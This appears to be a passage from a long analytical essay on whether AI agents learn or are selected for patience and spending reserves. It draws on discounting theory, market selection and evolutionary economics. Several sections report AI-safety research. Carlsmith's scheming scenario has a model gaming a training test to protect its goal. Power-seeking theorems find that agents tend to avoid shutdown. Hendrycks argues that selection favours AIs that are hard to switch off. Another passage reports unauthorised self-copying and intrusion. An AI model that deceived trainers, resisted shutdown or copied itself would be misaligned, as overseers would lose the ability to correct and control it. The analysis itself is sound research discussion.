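An agent that earns reward from what it consumes does best by finishing each episode with nothing left. Training penalizes unspent savings more than mild overspending. In the three-period example, moving 3 units of consumption from period 3 to period 1 lowers the return by 0.0009. Consuming 99 units in each period and leaving 3 unspent lowers it by 0.03, more than thirty times as much, because no extra consumption in another period offsets the loss.

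The agent's behavior in a longer task depends on which rule it learned. Two rules fit the three-period training episodes equally well. One is to consume a third of what is left, then half, then everything. The other is to divide what is left by the number of periods remaining. If a user gives the agent 300 units for six periods, the first rule leaves it with nothing after period 3, while the second has it consume 50 units in each period. If training episodes varied in length and the agent were told the length, only the second rule would fit them all.

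An agent that cannot tell when an episode will end has to keep some of its budget in reserve. If each period has a 10% chance of being the last, that risk acts like a discount factor of 0.9, and the best policy with logarithmic utility is to spend a tenth of the remaining budget each period. An agent that learns this policy never runs out of money and may look prudent, but its spending rate fits the risk in its training. It would spend too fast in a task where the chance of ending is 1% per period and the best policy is to spend a hundredth each time. After 20 periods it would have 12% of its budget left, compared with 82% under the best policy.

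All of this assumes that spending brings reward. If reward depends only on finishing a task, a habit of conserving can survive because training doesn't penalize it, and tasks with unexpected setbacks would reinforce it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes two experiments in which simple agents carried habits of both kinds into new settings. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it ignored the chests and collected keys it had no use for. In the other, an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them down as fast as possible. In new environments it caused deforestation, using up a resource it would need.

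According to the same paper, systems trained on a vast range of text probably would not make such crude errors, since any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. This is a good reason to expect fewer such errors. But in the games that Abels and colleagues studied, a model's answers about patience did not reliably predict its behavior, so a correct explanation is weak evidence that the model will keep a sensible reserve.

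### Goals that reach beyond the episode

An agent might also come to care about what happens after its episodes end. It could then save resources for later even though training never rewarded saving. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power afterwards.

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developer calls one, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which consequences can affect the updates to the model. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, and it may be much shorter. The two can differ, so resetting the task every day does not necessarily train an agent to ignore later days.

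Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 with what is effectively a savings problem. Each day, an agent could take a reward of 1 for itself or pass a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method learned to take the 1, as expected when each day is a separate episode. Another method, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that passed the reward on almost 90% of the time, although it also ignored later days' rewards.

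The reason, as Carlsmith understands it, is that Q-learning records the average reward that has followed each action. An agent that was generous yesterday receives 10 today whatever it does, and if it is generous again, Q-learning credits that 10 to generosity. Under the right starting conditions, the habit sustains itself. Krueger and colleagues also found that an outer loop of selection, in which the developer trains many agents and copies the more successful ones, can favor agents that pass the reward on. Developers apply a weaker form of this selection when they compare training methods and keep the ones that work best.

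Long-term goals could also arise when training does nothing to favor them. Carlsmith points out that goals do not come with time limits by default. A model trained on mathematics problems may learn the goal of solving the problem, which is simpler than the goal of solving it within five minutes. If the model measures time in tokens or simulated steps, a limit it learned in training may not correspond to any fixed amount of calendar time. Developers may also want long-term goals, and they can reward a model today for decisions they expect to raise a company's profit over years. The model may then learn to pursue long-run profit itself.

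A broader argument is that long-range thinking and long-range concern are hard to separate. Even a short task requires an agent to understand things that last, such as files, contracts and other people's plans. On this view, most ways of building an agent that can reason about these things over long periods will also make it act with the long term in mind. But an agent could understand the future without caring about it, just as many intelligent people understand compound interest and save nothing. This shows that a capable agent can be short-sighted, but not how often training would produce such an agent.

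Training works against all these routes because it penalises concern for the distant future whenever that concern reduces reward within the episode. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a problem and instead writes an appeal to the world to solve it within the next century. Training would correct that quickly. Developers can also look for goals that extend beyond the episode by offering a model a choice between gold coins now and more coins after the episode, and penalising it if it waits. Carlsmith warns that this test works less well once a model understands that it is in training, because it might take the coins now so that the developers leave its goal alone.

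Training therefore pushes against a long-term goal more strongly the more reward it makes the agent lose. An agent whose goal made it refuse to spend in the consumption example would lose a lot of reward, while an agent whose goal made it keep a few spare tokens after passing its tests would lose none.

### Options, power and the discount factor

Even an agent whose goals are unknown may have reason to hold resources, because they keep options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into theorems about agents that act optimally. They define the power an agent has in state s as

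POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted return available from s. E is an average over many possible reward functions, which assign rewards to states in different ways. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well under many different goals. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

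One theorem holds for every γ. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and a second action leads to a copy of that set, with different states in the same arrangement, plus some extra futures. If the two sets are otherwise separate, the second action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the first, counting all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Few real environments have this exact symmetry. A second theorem applies much more widely, but only at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run. Such agents tend to head for parts of the environment that offer more places to end up. They tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single place with no way out. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources.

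A small example shows how the discount factor, γ, affects the value of keeping options open. Suppose an agent can commit its whole budget to one project now, or hold the budget for one step and then choose among three others. A project pays the same reward at every step forever, the waiting step also pays a reward, and all five rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probability that holding the budget is better is 1/2 + γ/4. This is 50% at γ = 0, where the agent compares only the next two rewards, and 72.5% at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 75% as γ approaches 1. If the three projects become available only after 20 steps, the probability is 1/2 + γ²⁰/4, which is 53% at γ = 0.9 and 70% at γ = 0.99. An agent with a short effective horizon therefore has a reason to keep options it can use soon, but almost no reason to keep those it can use only later.

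A low discount factor (γ) may not remove power-seeking entirely. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedier policies might gather short-term power instead. At γ = 0, for example, the state with the most power can be the one that offers the most immediate moves.

These results concern optimal behavior, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) acknowledge that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They extend the argument to a range of other ways of making decisions, including ones that depend on learning. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects to the method of counting reward functions. An agent acts on the goal it has, so its behavior can't be inferred from what most shuffled versions of that goal would favor. The paper also gives an example in which the shutdown state is replaced with a large closed network of harmless states,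 such as counting different sheep. By the theorem, most shuffled versions of the goal would then favor entering the network. But if a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, their number is a poor guide to its behavior. Similarly, a larger budget reserve gives an agent more possible purchases, but that matters only if its goal makes some of them worth having.

The theorems also describe a different situation from the training of most language-model agents, even though both can involve γ = 1. Turner and colleagues' agent runs forever, so it can always use an option later. Most language-model agents train on episodes that end, and an option that takes three steps to use earns no reward when only two steps remain. Keeping options open near the end of an episode therefore brings such an agent no reward, and it has a reason to hold a reserve past that point only if it has acquired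 a goal that extends beyond the episode.

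## Whether competition favours patient agents

Unlike reward, competition can change a population of agents without changing how any of them behaves. This happens if agents that save come to hold most of the wealth while agents that overspend run out of money. Economists call this market selection. Their theorems show that it can strongly favour patience, but only where agents own wealth and keep what they save, which few AI agents do.

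### Thrifty and improvident households

Frank Ramsey conjectured at the end of his 1928 paper on saving that if people differ in patience, society will settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that work, own capital and cannot borrow. In the steady state, where nothing changes from one period to the next, the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household consumes exactly its wage.

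The interest rate produces this result. A household is content to keep its capital constant only if

β(1 + r) = 1

where r is the interest rate and β is the ordinary discount factor, which the first section called δ. A unit saved today becomes 1 + r units next period, and the household gives those units a weight of β. If the product is above 1, it gains by saving more. If the product is below 1, it gains by spending some of its capital.

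A household with a discount factor of 0.99 is willing to keep its wealth constant at an interest rate of about 1%. A household with a factor of 0.95 needs 5.3%. As the patient household saves, capital becomes more plentiful and its return falls, until only the patient household is willing to hold any. At 1%, the less patient household's discount factor times the gross return (1.01) is about 0.96. Because this is below 1, the household spends its capital until none is left.

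Becker's result describes the steady state but does not show that an economy gets there. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) proves that it does if time is continuous, as in Ramsey's own model. No matter how capital is divided at the start, the most patient household owns all of it from some date on. If time moves in steps, capital can cycle or fluctuate chaotically, and in one example the most patient household's capital repeatedly returns to zero.

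The impatient households in Becker's model keep their wages because they cannot borrow against them. Mitra and Sorger contrast this with a 1982 result by Truman Bewley for an economy without that borrowing limit, where every household except the most patient ends up consuming nothing.

### Patience and accurate beliefs

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, study agents that face an uncertain future and disagree about what is likely. They assume complete markets, in which agents can trade a claim on every possible event at every future date. Each agent has a survival index:

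s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of an event, q is the probability the agent gives it, and the sum is over all possible next events. The first term is higher for more patient agents. The second is a penalty for wrong beliefs, which is zero when the agent's probabilities are correct and grows as they move away from the truth. Regardless of attitudes to risk, any agent whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that its consumption falls towards zero.

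If two agents have logarithmic utility, the same beliefs, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, the ratio of the less patient agent's consumption to the more patient agent's shrinks by a factor of 0.95/0.99 each period. After 50 periods the ratio is about 13% of its initial level, and after 100 periods it is under 2%.

Suppose the patient agent has wrong beliefs that carry a penalty of 0.05, while the impatient agent's beliefs are accurate. The patient agent's index is −0.060 and the impatient agent's is −0.051, so the patient agent vanishes. This happens slowly, with its share relative to the impatient agent's typically halving every 79 periods.

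An agent incurs a penalty of 0.05 if it thinks a fair coin lands heads about 65% of the time. It puts 65% of its investment into claims that pay out on heads. If an accurate rival holds most of the wealth, the rival sets prices at even odds, and the mistaken agent multiplies its investment by 1.3 on heads and by 0.7 on tails. After one head and one tail, it has 91% of what it started with.

Inattention can bring a much larger penalty. If a setback happens one time in ten and an agent puts the chance at one in a hundred, the penalty is 0.144. With a discount factor of 0.99, that agent does as badly as an accurate agent with a factor of 0.86. An agent that ignores the setback completely incurs an infinite penalty, because it sells every claim it holds on that event and has nothing when the event occurs. Overestimating the chance also brings a penalty, which is 0.037 for an agent that puts it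 at one in five.

The table compares several agents with an accurate, unbiased rival whose discount factor is 0.99. All have logarithmic utility.

| Agent | Typical consumption relative to the rival after 50 periods (start = 100%) | Periods to lose half its ground |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.95, accurate | 13% | 17 |
| Discount factor 0.99, belief penalty 0.05 | 8% | 14 |
| Discount factor 0.99, treats a 10% risk as 1% | 0.07% | 5 |
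| Discount factor 0.99, present bias of 0.6 | 72% | 104 |
| Discount factor 0.99, present bias of 0.9 | 95% | 624 |

The theorem covers agents that discount exponentially. The last two rows apply the same arithmetic to savings rates. With logarithmic utility, an unbiased agent saves a share β of its wealth (99% here) each period. An agent that also multiplies the weight it gives every later period by 0.6 saves 98.3%, and the small difference compounds from period to period.

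### What a market rewards

Market selection penalizes small biases more heavily than training does. When a developer rewards the whole outcome, halving a small bias cuts the loss to about a quarter, because overspending early still earns some reward at the time. In a market, the enjoyment of spending adds nothing to an agent's wealth, so halving a small bias only halves the speed at which the agent's wealth falls behind. Over thousands of periods, a market could remove biases too small for training to correct.

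But competition favours agents with higher savings rates, whether or not they are biased. The present-biased agent in the fourth row saves 98.3% of its wealth and repeatedly breaks its own plans. It would still drive out an unbiased agent with a discount factor of 0.95, which saves 95%, follows its plans exactly, and is not undersaving by its own standard.

Blume and Easley's (2007) survey of this research, *Market Competition and Selection*, reports a similar problem for firms. Dutta and Radner modelled firms whose owners choose how much profit to withdraw. A firm that maximises the expected value of its payouts keeps only a limited reserve, and a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. The policies that give a firm the best chance of surviving therefore differ from the ones that serve its owners best. Strong selection among AI agents could likewise favour those that hold more in reserve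 than their users want.

Selection also cannot produce a trait that no competitor has. The economist Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that success goes to the relatively fastest, "even if all the competitors loaf". If every agent in a market learned the same overspending habit from the same training data, competition would only move wealth from one overspender to another.

### Where impatient agents keep their wealth

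The survival theorem requires a market for every risk. An accurate agent takes wealth from a mistaken one by betting against its mistakes, which it cannot do without a market for the bet. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that the theorem can fail when some of these markets are missing, and that attitudes to risk can then affect who survives.

Two faults can also cancel out when markets are missing. Suppose an agent has an income of 100 now and an equal chance of 50 or 100 next period, and can save only through a safe asset. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 that believes the low income has a 56% chance values the asset as highly as an agent with accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.99. The first agent's pessimism offsets its impatience, so the two save the same amount. In complete markets, the pessimist would overpay for claims that pay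 out when income is low and lose wealth to the accurate agent.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove that a trader with wrong beliefs can survive indefinitely in a two-trader economy, even if she is more impatient than the other trader, whose beliefs are accurate. Her errors can also affect prices.

Agents with accurate beliefs can also lose to agents with inaccurate ones. In an example in Blume and Easley, over-optimistic traders push up the price of an asset until saving earns a poor return. Rational traders respond by consuming more now. This is the right choice for them, but their low savings rate eventually drives them out of the market.

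Another exception can arise when agents with no wealth keep entering an economy. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) shows that such an economy can settle either in Becker's outcome, where the most patient agents own everything, or in one where less patient agents also hold capital. Public debt, a wage tax or a capital subsidy can move it from the first outcome to the second.

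The theorem also assumes that total resources stay within a fixed limit. Blume and Easley note that their conclusions still hold if resources grow slowly, but may fail if they grow too fast. The theorem therefore might not apply to agents competing for a rapidly growing supply of computing power.

### What selects AI systems

Most AI agents own nothing. An assistant that wastes its tokens on Monday gets a new allowance on Tuesday, and so does one that finished Monday's job with half its tokens left. Neither gains or loses wealth, so the process that impoverishes Becker's impatient households doesn't begin.

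Developers still select which models to release, partly by benchmark scores, and customers select which to use by price and usefulness. A popular model runs in more places and earns its developer more money to build a successor. This selection favours models that keep a sensible reserve only to the extent that customers notice the reserve and choose models because of it.

Benchmarks will often fail to show that an agent keeps too small a reserve, because a reserve matters only when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent needs its reserve in one task out of a thousand. A benchmark of 200 tasks has an 82% chance of containing no such task. If it contains none, an agent with no reserve would score as well as a careful one, and would also look more efficient if the careful agent uses tokens on planning.

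Automated trading comes closest to the conditions the theorems assume. Trading programs have capital, can reinvest their profits, and lose capital when they make bad decisions. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, analyse which learning programs survive in such a market. They measure each program's regret, which is how much less its wealth grew than it would have under the best fixed investment rule, chosen with hindsight. A program survives only if its regret stays within a fixed amount of every rival's.

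This is a demanding standard. Suppose a program's regret exceeds its rival's by ln T after T periods. Its average shortfall per period shrinks towards zero, which computer scientists would usually count as success, but after 1,000 periods its wealth relative to the rival's is a thousandth of what it was at the start. Easley and colleagues also find that a program with the true model among its hypotheses drives out such learners if it updates its beliefs perfectly, but loses to them if it keeps making even tiny errors in updating.

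Their analysis leaves out consumption and discounting, so it concerns accuracy rather than patience. In practice, a trading program loses wealth when its owner withdraws money. A fund whose owner takes out 5% each period falls behind an equally accurate fund whose owner takes out 1%, just as the agent with a discount factor of 0.95 fell behind the one with 0.99. The market would then select for patient owners, whether or not the program itself is patient.

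The case that competition favours patient agents is weaker for businesses that let an AI agent manage their cash. An agent that keeps too little in reserve could bankrupt its business, but the same model may also be working for thousands of other firms, including the bankrupt firm's competitors. The model would stay in use unless other customers heard about the failure and switched.

An agent that paid for its own computing from its earnings and could expand when it had money to spare would fit the theory much better. It would have something like wealth, and overspending would reduce its capacity to earn. Even then, an operator who topped up the agent's account after every loss would protect it from selection.

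### When speed beats reserves

Competition can also favor agents that act quickly and hold little in reserve. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents buying on behalf of customers negotiate with agents selling on behalf of businesses. Every model tested as a buyer strongly favored the first proposal it received. Buyers chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and in many cases almost never chose the third. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first.

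Even the least biased buyer, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. If a selling agent paused to check whether it could afford to fulfil an order, and the pause moved its proposal from first place to third, it would have to earn 4.5 times as much per sale to make the check worthwhile. A market of such buyers would favour sellers that skip the check, at least until unfulfilled orders began to cost those sellers money.

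The buyers' haste need not come from discounting, though it may look like impatience. *Magentic Marketplace* interprets it as taking the first acceptable offer without really comparing. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, treats avoiding this effect as a precondition for measuring a model's preferences. The simulated market was also static, so agents could not learn from earlier purchases. With repeated dealings, buyers might learn to wait, or their owners might learn to replace them.

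Whether competition favours patient agents also depends on how long it lasts. For example, two agents might spend their budgets on making copies of themselves. In a good period, whatever they spend doubles. One period in ten is bad, and they lose everything they did not hold in reserve. One agent always spends its whole budget, and the other always keeps half in reserve.

The agent without a reserve usually wins a short contest. After five periods, it has a 59% chance of having met no setback, in which case it is 32 times its original size, while the cautious agent is 7.6 times its own. But it usually loses a long contest, because after 20 periods it has an 88% chance of having lost everything. If developers replace a model before its first serious setback, competition will favour the version that kept no reserve.

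The effect of competition also depends on who bears the loss when an agent saves too little. If the loss falls on the user after the sale, or on the public, the developer may keep the gains from the agent's speed without paying for the shortfall.

### The dispute over natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more broadly that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection, because systems differ from one another, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects this process to favour systems that are useful, merely appear useful, are hard to switch off, or gain power. An agent with more resources can do more for its owner, so owners adopt it more widely.

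If this is right, competition would produce agents that accumulate resources. Hendrycks does not discuss discounting, though, and an agent could be very good at obtaining computing power but use all of it at once. Agents that appear useful can also spread without being thrifty, since their users may see confident budget reports and never check the accounts.

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that the argument is verbal and needs a formal model, and that economics and evolutionary biology have many such models. Models of saving support his objection, because small changes in their assumptions, such as removing one market or admitting newcomers, can decide whether impatient agents lose everything.

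In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy the three conditions but deny that it must favour selfish traits. They compare it to breeding domestic animals. People have bred many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and a dog that attacks people may never reproduce. Likewise, people decide which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. Companies also copy ideas from one another, so successful traits do not stay within a single line of descent.

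On this account, an AI agent saves as much as its breeder wants it to. Customers could get agents that budget carefully, or ones that spend freely if they care only about fast answers. Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated system need not be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs.

The two sides disagree about how commercial competition affects those wishes. Hendrycks points out that developers moved from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could inspect, to more capable systems that they understand far less well. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries, with the help of regulation, liability and, for airlines, passengers who valued safety. The comparison suggests that competition would favour adequate reserves only if someone recorded the failures that a lack of reserves causes and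 the developer lost money because of them.

Selection by customers can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behavior such as disinformation increased in nine of ten comparisons. Human readers preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. That increase is small, and the experiment did not test saving, but it shows how approval can select for persuasiveness at the expense of qualities that the audience cannot easily check, which often include an agent's reserve.

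Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Natural selection could then favor systems that seize resources and resist being switched off. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment.

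Selection in an ecosystem would favor whichever agents left the most copies, and these still might not be the patient ones. In the copying example, either the spender or the saver can leave more copies, depending on how often setbacks come. Selection works the same way in living things, and may have favored some impatience in them.

Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that such a scenario is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have broken into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They add that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour in tests, which seldom reveal rare catastrophic failures. An inadequate reserve is a fault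 of this kind, since it may have no visible effect until an emergency.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable way to tell when a deployment becomes able to evolve. To judge whether competition in a deployment favours saving, it would be especially useful to know whether agents keep what they do not spend and whether agents with more resources run more copies of themselves.

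## Evolved impatience and agents without appetites

The third argument for erasure is that human impatience evolved and works through hunger and other appetites, which AI agents don't have. They do lack this likely cause of overspending, but impatience also had an evolutionary advantage that applies to anything that may be interrupted, including an agent without a body.

### Why evolution favored some impatience

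Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, so a basic question is how an animal should trade a birth this year against a birth next year. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, answer it for a large population whose members can reproduce at several ages and face the same chance of death each year. Selection favors individuals who discount future births at the rate

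ln φ − ln S

where φ is the factor by which the population grows each year and S is the yearly chance of survival. The first term is the population growth rate and the second is the death rate. Suppose both are 2%. A parent who puts off a birth for a year has a 2% chance of dying first, and in the meantime everyone else's descendants become 2% more numerous. Waiting pays only if it produces about 4% more offspring. Nobody does this calculation, but Robson and Samuelson argue that people's preferences for food, shelter and status evolved according to what those things did for reproduction.

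A constant rate gives exponential discounting, and the predicted discount rate is low. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates, based on modern hunter-gatherers, that annual mortality during human evolution ranged from 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds, while the population hardly grew. Studies of people today have estimated discount rates as high as 12% to 20% a year.

Risks that strike everyone at once, such as droughts and epidemics, can explain part of this gap. Suppose that 98% of people survive an ordinary year, but one year in fifty kills 90% of the population, young and old alike. For the population to stay constant in the long run, it must grow by about 4.6% in each ordinary year. A parent who delays a birth in an ordinary year falls behind by that 4.6%, plus the ordinary death rate of 2%. The disasters do not change this trade-off, because they cut everyone's descendants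 in the same proportion, so the evolved discount rate is 6.6%. Long-run growth plus average mortality, which includes the disasters, is only 3.8%.

When shared risks affect some ages more than others, the discount rate can also fall over a lifetime. Robson and Samuelson call this a present bias, but it depends on the person's age, not on how soon a reward comes. The best trade-off between ages 9 and 10 is the same whether the individual considers it at age 1 or age 9, so this bias would never make people abandon their own savings plans.

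In 1994 the anthropologist Alan Rogers used similar reasoning to predict that the real interest rate should be about 2% a year. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, accept his basic insight but show that the prediction does not follow. His formula does not describe an evolutionary equilibrium, and his result depends on a particular kind of transfer between generations that need not occur.

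### When impatience protects its owner

Patience is usually an advantage for someone who saves and invests alone, as it is for the patient households that end up owning all the capital. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) shows that patience can be a weakness when other people make threats.

In the Farmer-Sheriff game, a farmer invests wheat in the first period and harvests in the second. A sheriff invests in the means of punishment, demands a share of the harvest, and in the third period punishes a farmer who has not paid. The punishment comes one period after the payment, so the most the sheriff can extract is the damage the punishment would do, multiplied by the farmer's discount factor. A sheriff who can see that a farmer is impatient therefore demands less.

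Impatient farmers also invest less, but this reduces their farming income only slightly. If output rises with the cube root of investment, a farmer with a discount factor of 0.8 earns 1.6% less from farming than one with a factor of 1, while the sheriff's demand falls by 28%. Levine and colleagues prove that, under a range of conditions, some impatient farmers remain once the population settles. Sheriffs evolve towards full patience, because patient sheriffs invest more in their threats. The population as a whole would be better off with patient farmers and impatient sheriffs.

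The game explains a low discount factor but not broken plans. Impatience is the only way the farmers in the game can commit themselves. An AI agent that negotiates for its user could face similar threats, but its developer could train it to refuse demands backed by threats without changing its patience.

### Unknown hazards and the hyperbolic curve

A hazard is anything that may stop an agent from collecting a reward, such as death, an interruption or a broken promise. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that uncertainty about a hazard can produce hyperbolic discounting. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues set out the derivation in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) and apply it to learning agents.

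If the hazard has a known, constant rate λ, the chance that a reward is still available after a delay t is e^(−λt). An agent that cares equally about all periods should still multiply the reward by this chance, and so it discounts exponentially. Now suppose the agent does not know λ and thinks low rates more likely than high ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k. Its chance of collecting the reward is the average over all possible rates:

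D(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

Integrating over every λ from zero upwards gives the hyperbolic discount function. The curve flattens because a reward that has survived a long delay probably faced a low hazard from the start. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* how the agent should revise its estimate of the hazard as time passes. With k = 0.25 per day, the expected hazard starts at 25% a day and falls to 2.9% a day once the reward has survived thirty days.

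Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that this revision stops the agent from breaking its plans. In the first section's choice between 50 units in thirty days and 60 a day later, the hyperbolic discounter planned to wait for the 60 but took the 50 when the day came. An agent that discounts only because of an unknown hazard also plans to wait, but by day 30 it has learned that the hazard is probably low. It gives the extra day a weight of 8.5/8.75, or 0.97, so it values the 60 at 58 and waits as planned.

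Dasgupta and Maskin derive reversals from a different uncertainty, about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 5, while the blackberries are worth 12 and should ripen on day 10. Each crop has a 9% chance of ripening on each day before its due date, and crows may eat the fruit first, at a hazard rate of 10% a day. At the start, the blackberries are the better prospect, at 7.3 against 6.9, and much of their value comes from the chance that they ripen early. If neither crop has ripened after four days, the raspberries are due the next day and become the better prospect, at 9.1 against 8.6.

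The bird is now right to switch. Dasgupta and Maskin regard cravings as evolved substitutes for this kind of calculation. A craving for the nearer reward leads the animal to the right choice in the situations it usually meets, but can mislead it when the timing of rewards is unusual.

Robson and Samuelson are wary of such explanations, which build risk into preferences, because they would rather keep what an individual wants separate from what it can get. The difference matters in a new environment, where an agent that merely believes rewards are at risk will become more patient once it learns they are safe, but an agent with a built-in preference for early rewards will not.

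### Building the curve into learning agents

A single training discount factor suits an agent that faces a known, constant hazard. To handle an unknown hazard, Fedus and colleagues trained agents to estimate the value of each action under many discount factors at once, and took a weighted average of the estimates.

In Pathworld, a simple environment used to test the method, the agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. The first path takes 1 step and gives a reward of 1, the second takes 4 steps and gives 2, the third takes 9 steps and gives 3, and so on. Each test run has its own hidden hazard, which averages 0.05 per step. The agent that averaged over discount factors estimated the paths' true values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single factor. The averaging agent's error rose to 0.493 when it assumed twice the true average hazard.

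An agent with a single discount factor can pick the best path and still misjudge the others. A path that takes 100 steps and yields a reward of 10 is worth 1.67 on average here, because some runs turn out to be quite safe, but a discount factor of 0.975 puts its value at 0.80. An agent using that factor would give up far too easily on distant rewards if the nearer ones disappeared.

Fedus and colleagues also tried the method on 19 Atari video games, where it beat a strong existing agent on 14. But an agent that learned about the same range of horizons and acted on a single discount factor did about as well, so the improvement came from learning about several horizons, not from discounting hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounting helps an agent only if it faces an unknown hazard and must choose between small early rewards and large late ones.

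### Why mortality explains so little

Mortality alone cannot explain how impatient people and animals are. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, note that earlier work found the discount rates predicted from mortality to be 10 to 100 times lower than observed rates. They look for the rest of the explanation in the situations where people choose. Under their rule, a person waits while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate and collects the reward when the two rates become equal.

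Under this rule, a reward that grows slowly affects behavior in the same way as a high discount rate. Food spoils and money can earn interest, so a person who discounts the future equally for both will seem more impatient about food. Experimenters who measure only choices can mistake expectations about spoilage or interest for impatience.

Risk slows the growth of a reward in the same way. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, it lowers the effective growth rate by ησ²/2, where σ is the volatility of the reward and η is the person's aversion to risk. With a volatility of 20% a year and η = 3, the reduction is 6 percentage points, more than the hunter-gatherers' mortality at any of the ages above. The effect is much stronger near subsistence, where a person with 20% more than the minimum needed to live is six times as risk-averse as a rich person with the same η. Poor people may therefore take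 money early even if they care about the future as much as rich people do.

A token budget can create similar pressure. An agent with barely enough tokens to finish its task could run out if it took a gamble that would save tokens on average, so it may reasonably choose a safe option now. An observer could mistake this for short-sightedness.

Tannira and Bettencourt described mechanisms that can make steep discounting reasonable, but they did not derive quasi-hyperbolic present bias or explain why people so often plan to save and then spend.

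### Thirst and immediate rewards

Appetite may help explain why people undersave. In 1996 the economist George Loewenstein argued that visceral influences, such as hunger, thirst, pain and craving, can crowd out a person's other aims while they last, and that people underestimate these influences beforehand. Someone can therefore sincerely plan to save and still spend when the urge comes.

*Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* (Brown, 2008) describes two saving experiments that Brown ran with Zhikang Eric Chua and Colin Camerer. Participants went through a simulated life of 30 periods with randomly varying income and chose how much to spend in each. Spending formed a habit that made later spending less satisfying, so the best plan was to save heavily at first.

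In the first experiment, 72 students in Singapore and California played seven such lives for money. Half learned only from their own experience. In their first life these students spent too much until about period 20, but by the fourth their spending was statistically indistinguishable from the best plan. The other half first saw the records of three earlier players (the highest earner, the lowest earner and one chosen at random), and they came close to the best plan in their first life.

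In the second experiment, the reward in one of the lives was a soft drink instead of money. The 52 participants had agreed not to drink anything for four hours, and they ate salty snacks on arrival. Half received each sip immediately after choosing it, and the rest received it ten minutes later. Those who drank immediately spent too much early on and ended up with less, an average of 179 ml compared with 226 ml. They overspent in fewer periods than the others (41% compared with 51%), but by much larger amounts.

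Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 80 ml in each group, so the difference is only modest evidence. Brown's estimates of present bias were β = 0.62 if participants foresaw their own lapses and β = 0.72 if they did not. These are fairly close to the estimates from household wealth and debt.

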